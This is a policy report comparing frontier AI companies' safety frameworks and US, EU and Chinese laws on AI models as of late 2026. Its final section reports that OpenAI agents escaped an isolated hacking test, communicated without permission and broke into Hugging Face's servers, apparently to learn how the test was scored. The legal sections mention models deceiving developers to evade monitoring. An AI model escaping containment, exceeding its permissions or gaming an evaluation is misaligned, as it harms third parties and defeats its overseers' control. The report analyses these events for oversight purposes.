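Anthropic faced a similar problem that spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) of 7 April describes as the company's most capable model to date. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave access only to partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. But hacking is not one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework, so the framework did not require the restriction. The two companies responded similarly to much the same danger, but only OpenAI had a written threshold for it.

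### How do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ?

These three companies published versions of their frameworks in 2025, and may have changed them since.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more exploratory. The company tests its most powerful models regularly and sets early warnings below the thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before launching it externally. The 2025 revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment, but only for the thresholds on advanced AI research.

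Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers a shorter list of risks: cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its test is whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. If the risk is high, Meta does not release the model and limits access to a core research team while it works on safeguards. If the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it, Meta stops development. That is firmer than any consequence in Anthropic's current policy, but the threshold is hard to reach, because Meta can argue that its model does not uniquely enable anything if another company's model already offers similar help.

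xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 mostly measures how a model behaves. To deploy a system, xAI wants it to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. Training a model to refuse can satisfy the limit on answers without removing any knowledge. That may be adequate for a chatbot on xAI's own servers, but it is a poor guide to what the same model could do after a user had trained it to comply.

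Internal models are a problem for this approach too, because staff may use versions with weaker refusals. According to Mowshowitz, xAI founder Elon Musk said in 2026 that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If so, it is not obvious who would notice that an internal model needed closer examination.

### Which dangers are missing?

The developers' risk lists overlap most on biological and chemical weapons and least on manipulation. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion or hacking.

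Another of a company's policies may still cover a danger that is not on the list. Anthropic, for example, deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But these do not necessarily require an assessment before release, and customers who break a usage policy already have access to the model. Mowshowitz finds the exclusion of hacking odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks companies have to deal with such attacks in practice.

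A listed danger can also get less testing than its description suggests. Anthropic's research threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company's evaluations focus on AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess. Anthropic did examine other fields for the August report, partly through interviews. One person estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%.

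### What if a model is not at the frontier?

A framework for frontier models needs a way to decide which models count as frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This may have been a reasonable judgement about the danger, since OpenAI already had more capable models on the market, but without a system card outsiders had less evidence to check it against.

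Anthropic took a different approach to Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that it did not advance the company's frontier but was tested under the policy anyway. Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The current policy makes it harder to leave out a weaker model altogether because Risk Reports cover all the models the company has deployed publicly, but they can treat similar models as a group.

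Companies can also release a model before they report on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month. People were therefore using these models before anyone outside could see whether the company had followed its framework, although the delays do not show that the companies had skipped the tests.

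### Who is neither staff nor the public?

Anthropic's scope clause divides the company's models into those deployed publicly and those deployed internally. Some users, such as contractors, do not fit easily into either group, and Anthropic found a serious gap in the case of contractors.

Anthropic has filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with the company's models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so none of the exchanges went to review, and Anthropic could find harmful ones later only by going back to the raw transcripts. The contractors had been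 vetted by outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even someone seeking help with a known weapon.

The policy did allow different treatment for such users. Since October 2024, it had let Anthropic use access controls and monitoring instead of the full safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. The exception was reasonable as written, but it depended on someone noticing who was using it, and for these contractors the access controls were weak and the monitoring had largely failed.

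Anthropic later had a model search every message sent on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers look for weaknesses. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it hasn't found. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

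Models for government customers may also fall outside the categories in Anthropic's current policy. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said it had tested them as rigorously as its other models. But a model available only to an intelligence agency is arguably neither public nor internal under the policy's wording. If a Risk Report did cover such a model, Anthropic could redact details for national security reasons. It would have to disclose that it had made a redaction, but not what it removed.

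### What happens after others get the weights?

Of the five companies, Meta has relied most on publishing weights. A framework can require a test before publication, but the developer can't control the copies afterward. Anyone who downloads a copy can train away its refusals, as with the Chinese models.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to test for what other people might turn the model into. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights or letting customers fine-tune a model may require a new assessment. Before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's High capability threshold. This is a better test than checking how often the original model refuses. But it cannot cover every later training method, and the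 framework has no way to withdraw the model if one of them brings it to High.

With a closed model, the developer can do more about modifications. It can check customers' fine-tuning data and cut off their access. But a company that builds an agent on the developer's API may give the model new tools, such as access to a laboratory's ordering system. The developer will review the new combination only if it knows about it and thinks the change is big enough.

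### How did Anthropic judge Claude Mythos 5.2?

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Although access to Mythos is restricted, the policy still covers the model because Fable is public and is the same underlying model.

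Anthropic had to decide whether the model crossed CB-2, which it does if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which 16 participants worked on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. These are presumably safer substitutes for work on real weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

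- Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage task, and 14 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The model was very good at literature search and computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of trial would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

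His complaint about the missing number seems right, although Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, found that the judgement on the previous model also rested mostly on trials in which people found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Such trials can be more realistic than automated tests, but they take skilled people and time, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only about ten weeks apart.

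In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that it did not think the model had met the research threshold. The next day, the company filed an amended share prospectus stating that it had determined that "we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading. The policy allows for this because the threshold counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

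The consequences are less clear. The plans for this threshold include outside review of Risk Reports, but the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one or if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that itself crosses the threshold. The trust did not request a review of the August report. Unless it does, Anthropic could argue that it does not need one yet, because the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. Mowshowitz objects to the finding on Mythos 5.2 itself, citing a METR estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

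### How does a company change its own scope?

A company can change what its framework covers by publishing a new version. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but no outsider has to agree.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold from covering AI that could "significantly help" threat actors develop new weapons to covering AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the revised threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

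The difference mattered almost immediately, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which reads much like the old threshold. In the trial of Mythos 5.2, the large time savings would count as significant help on most readings, but the low feasibility scores suggest that the model could not replace a specialist. The same evidence could therefore have led to a different verdict in early May, under the old threshold.

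There is a reasonable case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, and even a good search engine might meet that standard. If the main obstacle to a new weapon is a shortage of a few hundred experts, it makes sense to ask whether AI can replace them. Mowshowitz accepts this as a main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For example, a model might make a mediocre team much more productive without replacing anybody.

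Mowshowitz also worries about the timing of such changes. The original idea behind these frameworks was that a company would decide in advance what to do if a model reached a certain level. If the company can redefine the level as a model approaches it, the commitment becomes much weaker. He wants a higher bar for such changes, though he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions.

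A company can still meet a threshold after narrowing it. In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the research threshold, so that it would not count as crossed if AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Four months later the company announced that it had met the threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the entire persuasion category from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing, arguing that the need for a response from society does not excuse OpenAI from acting too. The previous version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Under the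 revised framework, a model's reaching that level would not by itself trigger any safeguards.

Laws can make it harder for developers to narrow their safety frameworks, and some companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published one in May but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

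### The five frameworks at each stage

| Framework | Research and training | Internal deployment | Open-weight release | Public service at home | Use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed point for assessment; delays only in two situations | Models with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | No separate rule | All public models, in regular Risk Reports | As at home |
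| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards required at Critical | Includes misalignment risks | May need a new assessment | Safeguards required at High | As at home |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests of the most powerful models | Safety review of large-scale use at the thresholds for advanced AI research | Presumably reviewed like other external launches | Safety review once a model reaches a threshold | As at home |
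| Meta, February 2025 | Development stops at critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | Core research team only, at high risk | No release at high risk | No release at high risk | As at home |
| xAI, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Limits on behaviour may not survive retraining | Limits on restricted answers and dishonesty | As at home |

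## Who is bound by a framework, and what do Western laws add?

A safety framework binds only the company that publishes it, and many capable developers have never published one. California now requires the largest developers to have a framework and comply with it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU imposes its own duties on providers of general-purpose models. These laws cover more of a company's internal activity than China's service rules do, but regulators still depend mostly on what the company chooses to measure and report.

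### Which developers have a framework?

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had a safety framework in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve are among the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, either at the Seoul summit in May 2024 or later. The original signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

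Eight of the twenty had not kept the promise in full. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a policy for on-device AI. Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and three Chinese companies had published nothing that METR counted.

| Promise | Chinese companies that made it | Framework on METR's list by December 2025? |
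|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu | No |
| Seoul commitments, joined later | MiniMax and 01.AI | No |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek | None of them |

The December 2024 commitments came from a Chinese industry alliance. The signatories promised, among other things, to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models and to be more open about what the models can do.

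DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 now serves at least part of the purpose of a framework. Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance were not on the list either. Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability, which shows that a company can take precautions without a framework. But an aim announced at a product launch is easier to drop than a policy with thresholds and a procedure.

### Who needs a framework in California and New York?

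California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework only from "large frontier developers". A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

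New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her earlier objection that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced that version with a text close to California's, which differs mainly in reporting.

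| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
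| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act |

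The revenue test leaves a gap for companies that train large models but earn little. A start-up that raises several billion dollars, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing has to report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it needs no framework, and it doesn't have to send the regulator summaries of the risks from internal use. If it later releases the model, its public report need only cover basics such as the supported languages and intended uses. The fines for breaking the main duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to large developers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law.

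The compute test leaves out some large models too. China's draft export controls also have a size test, so they would restrict a model with 2 trillion parameters trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, but neither American law would cover it.

The New York act covers foreign companies too, because it applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If Alibaba, which easily passes the revenue test, offered New Yorkers a model above the compute threshold, it would have to publish a framework and register with the state. A fine would be hard to collect from a developer with no office or assets in the United States.

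### How much of the framework does the law decide?

SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The company must also describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It decides where the thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses one, but it must then follow the framework it wrote.

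In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely passes the revenue test. The attorney general has to bring the case, because the act does not let private citizens sue.

The laws are modest partly because stricter bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary approaches, finds that the bills that became law were the ones that mirrored industry practice.

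Legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

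This definition covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own initiative, but arguably not one that helps a human hacker do so under the hacker's close direction. It is still broader on hacking than Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for hacking and so would probably not satisfy SB 53 by itself. The definition does not list large-scale persuasion.

A company can still lower its own standards. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval. If it keeps a stricter voluntary policy alongside the legal one, it can change the voluntary policy without following this procedure, provided it doesn't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

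### What do regulators learn about internal use?

Both laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Developers must also send the regulator a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. China's service rules have no equivalent.

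The public learns much less, because a developer owes a public transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, including for copying and modification, so publishing weights counts. There is an exception for giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. This exception would probably have covered the 50,000 contractors who used Anthropic's models without working bioweapon filters, so their access alone would not have triggered a public report.

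The incident rules have a surprising hole as well. Both states define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

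If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident to either state. The last item, deception by a model, is the only one that does not require actual harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. A harder case is a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else.

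### Whom does EU law bind?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. There is no revenue test, and a developer cannot avoid the heaviest duties by publishing the weights under an open-source licence. The 9 × 10^24 model would fall just short of this threshold too, although the European Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

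A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the act. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Meta and the Chinese companies must still obey the act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance another way.

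The code requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Framework for models with systemic risk. It overlaps with what most of the American signatories already do, but may matter more to Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework.

### Does the AI Act cover models used only inside a company?

The question matters in practice because developers often use models before the public does. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Meta's 2026 framework has its own definition of internal deployment.

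Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, set out the argument that the act does apply:

1. The act covers AI systems that a provider "puts into service", and Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. For general-purpose models, as distinct from systems, the act refers only to placing them on the market. But Recital 97 says a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
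3. A company that gives a model tools, permissions and access to its own servers has usually built such a system.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption no longer applies once a model is doing useful work, because it has then gone into service. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. They read this as covering AI such as models built for safety experiments, and argue that speeding up work on a commercial product is a different activity.

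A harder objection is that Recital 97 also says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that summarises staff meetings fits that description. An agent that writes most of the code for the company's next chatbot is hard to call inessential, so the exception may not exempt the developers whose internal use is most worrying. Recitals guide how EU law is interpreted but do not create duties on their own.

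Location matters too, because Article 3(11) refers to own use in the EU. The argument for coverage is fairly strong if engineers in Dublin use an internal model, and much weaker if only engineers in San Francisco use it, though the act also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. In May 2026 Pistillo still described the whole matter as an open question. For now, the text is unclear but doesn't leave a definite gap in scope, and the Commission or a court could settle the matter without a new law.

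The difficult case is a model that the company never releases. The answer matters less for models that it later releases, because the code requires signatories to assess systemic risks over a model's whole life cycle, including the period before release. The code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. They found that internal models could fall outside all four.

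The first gap is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention extensive internal use, but neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but "deploy" means releasing it outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that stays in its custody.

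They also count New York's territorial limit as a weakness. The limit probably matters little for public chatbots, since people in New York can nearly always use them. It could matter for an internal model that a company develops and runs entirely in California, but SB 53 would then apply.

The laws also leave a gap because they require assessments at particular moments, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company has nothing to disclose between reports if it considers each change too small to matter. The EU's code is more flexible because it requires a new assessment when a provider has reason to think its earlier safety case is "materially undermined", though the provider also makes that judgement.

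Public models also change quickly, but a release is visible and triggers a new public report. Nothing comparable happens when a team gives an internal agent permission to start training runs.

The last gap, regulators' lack of information, seems the most serious because it makes the other two hard to detect. Regulators can examine a public model themselves, and users, researchers and journalists report on it. For an internal model, they rely on the company or a whistleblower. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first need to know whom to ask. New York's register will list large developers, but not their internal models or what those models can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of information with oversight of US nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and have access to monitoring data.

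California and New York require regular reports, but these are summaries that leave out the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way in either law to check them. EU regulators may get even less. Kwon and Casper think they would mainly see a high-level framework for a purely internal model, because the code requires detailed Model Reports only when a company places a model on the market. But they also read Recital 97 as counting many internal models as placed on the market. If that reading is right, the company might owe a detailed report.

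Some of this could change without new legislation. The amended RAISE Act, which became law two months after the paper, lets New York's regulator write implementing rules and consider further reporting requirements. Those rules could define "extensively". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but "extensively" is not among the terms it must cover.

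### What did the US government do in June 2026?

The federal government had no framework law to apply when Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger models in June 2026, so it used other means. *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an opinion piece by Hogue-Spears for compliance officers, describes them.

On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order also called for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide which models qualified for the scheme. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

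Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both models on 9 June. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both offline worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Mythos returned first, for approved American organisations, and Fable returned for users everywhere on 1 July.

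The government applied a softer form of control to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI limited the model to trusted partners from 26 June, then released it widely on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

The Commerce Department's action does not fit any of the frameworks or state laws. A framework applies when a model reaches a capability threshold, and SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model. The department's order instead depended on who was using the model. The department issued it after launch, regardless of Anthropic's own assessment, and it also affected Americans because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. Hogue-Spears describes the order as making no exception for foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so it may have covered internal use too.

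It also treated the use of a hosted model as something export law could control, whereas China's October draft does not count API access as an export. Controlling models through export law gives the government no direct power over an American who misuses one, and it would achieve little against a model whose weights were already public.

Hogue-Spears argues that China's system is more predictable because companies know in advance what they must submit, while Washington relies on requests and emergency orders. That is a fair point about procedure, but the published Chinese tests do not measure hacking ability, which is what worried Washington. A Chinese developer could therefore meet every published requirement with a model as capable as Mythos 5.

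### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Since late 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, with limited success so far. The law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War* that an executive order cannot override a state law on its own. The administration therefore has to persuade Congress or the courts. According to Manatt, a federal task force was looking at SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act, and one possible argument was that such laws unconstitutionally compel companies to speak.

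The Justice Department made its first intervention against a state AI law in April 2026, when it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). There has been no sign of a similar case against SB 53. The compelled speech argument could apply to SB 53 because it requires companies to publish information, but a duty to describe safety tests is quite different from a duty to prevent discriminatory results.

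*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that states have continued to legislate on AI. The Illinois legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill in May.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also set federal requirements for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

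The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could override three state laws on frontier developers.

LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers. LawAI thought the suspension of Fable showed that the government needed a transparent and legally sound way to deal with dangerous models.

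A Senate draft reported in September would go further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a regulator block a dangerous model. If the draft passed, a developer might no longer have to send California a summary every three months, but the federal government could stop it from releasing a model. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January.

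## How do the rules apply to the same model and to real cases?

Two hypothetical companies each use 3 × 10^26 operations to train the same general-purpose model, which has 2.5 trillion parameters. One is in Hangzhou and has never published a safety framework. The other is in San Francisco, has published a framework and earns well over $500 million a year. Both companies let their engineers work with the model, publish its weights, open a chatbot at home and sell it abroad.

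The model is large by any of the legal tests. Its training compute is three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. It also meets two of the three conditions in China's draft export controls, any one of which would be enough.

### One large model in two countries

The table covers the rules in each company's home country as they stood in early December 2026 and leaves out general laws on data, networks and crime. "Binding" means that at least one legal duty specific to AI or to technology exports applies. "Guidance only" means official advice or a promise the company has no legal duty to keep.

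| Stage | Hangzhou company, no framework | San Francisco company, with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Binding: ethics review by its own committee, and perhaps by outside experts | Binding: publish a framework and follow it |
| Internal deployment | Unclear: the ethics measures may not cover a finished model that staff use | Binding: review the risk assessment before extensive use and send the state regular summaries |
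| Open-weight release | Binding: register the release as an export | Binding: publish a transparency report |
| Public service at home | Binding: security assessment, filing and responsibility for output | Binding: publish a transparency report |
| Use abroad through an API or app | Nothing | Binding: as at home |
| Use abroad on a customer's own servers | Binding: register the export | Binding: as at home |

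The San Francisco company has a binding duty at every stage, but most of these duties are to write a framework, follow it and report. The company chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that this model never reaches one. No Californian official tests the model before launch, whereas the Hangzhou company cannot in practice open its chatbot until officials have tested it and issued a filing number.

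The Chinese tests measure other things, however. None of the binding duties in the Hangzhou column requires anyone to test whether the model can help build a weapon or break into a network. If the table covered only dangerous capabilities, most of that column would read "guidance only" or "nothing".

Export registration is a particularly light duty, and the licences due to replace it will be automatic for open releases. The commerce ministry also plans automatic licences for technology exported to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad. So if the Hangzhou company served customers in Jakarta from its own data centre there, it might have to do little more than report the export.

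Foreign law narrows the difference between the two companies. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to either company if it offers the model in the EU. If the San Francisco company opens its chatbot to the mainland public, it has to follow the same filing rules as its Chinese rival. The Hangzhou company may also need a framework from January 2027, when New York's law will cover it if it offers the model there and passes the revenue test.

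### What changes with a smaller model?

Now suppose the model has 1 trillion parameters, its developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train it, and neither company has ever trained anything larger.

| Duty | Larger model | Smaller model | What decides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ethics review | Binding | Binding | Doing AI research and development |
| Chinese filing | Binding | Binding | Offering a public service that could influence opinion |
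| Chinese export registration | Binding | Unclear: depends on the ranking | Compute, parameters, rank or training data |
| Californian framework, summaries and reports | Binding | Guidance only: the company's own framework | Training compute and revenue |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Binding | Binding | Training compute and the EU market |

In California, the company no longer has legal duties under SB 53, although its voluntary framework may still promise tests. Some of these duties would return if the company used a little over 2 × 10^25 more operations to fine-tune the model or train it with reinforcement learning, because the law counts those operations toward its threshold. If the company had already trained the larger model, it would still need a framework, but it would not owe a transparency report for the smaller one.

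In mainland China, the chatbot would have to go through the same filing procedure whatever the size of its model, as long as the public could use it in the same way.

China's export draft could still cover the smaller model under its third condition, which applies to models ranked in the world's top ten. This is the only condition DeepSeek-V4-Pro meets, although 荣 expects the model to face no real restriction because DeepSeek has already published its full weights. A new model with 1 trillion parameters would not have that exemption before its release. If it ranked ninth, its developer would have to register before exporting it, but the draft does not say whose ranking counts. The entry is therefore "unclear" rather than "nothing". Training on "important data" would also subject the model to the controls.

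### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

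OpenAI's framework applied, but it may not have required much, because it calls for full safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. Below that, OpenAI has to keep a High model suitably secure, which seems to mean preventing theft more than preventing agents from escaping.

SB 53, in force since January, required OpenAI to follow its own framework and to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. A test with more than a thousand agents might count as extensive use, but the law does not define the term.

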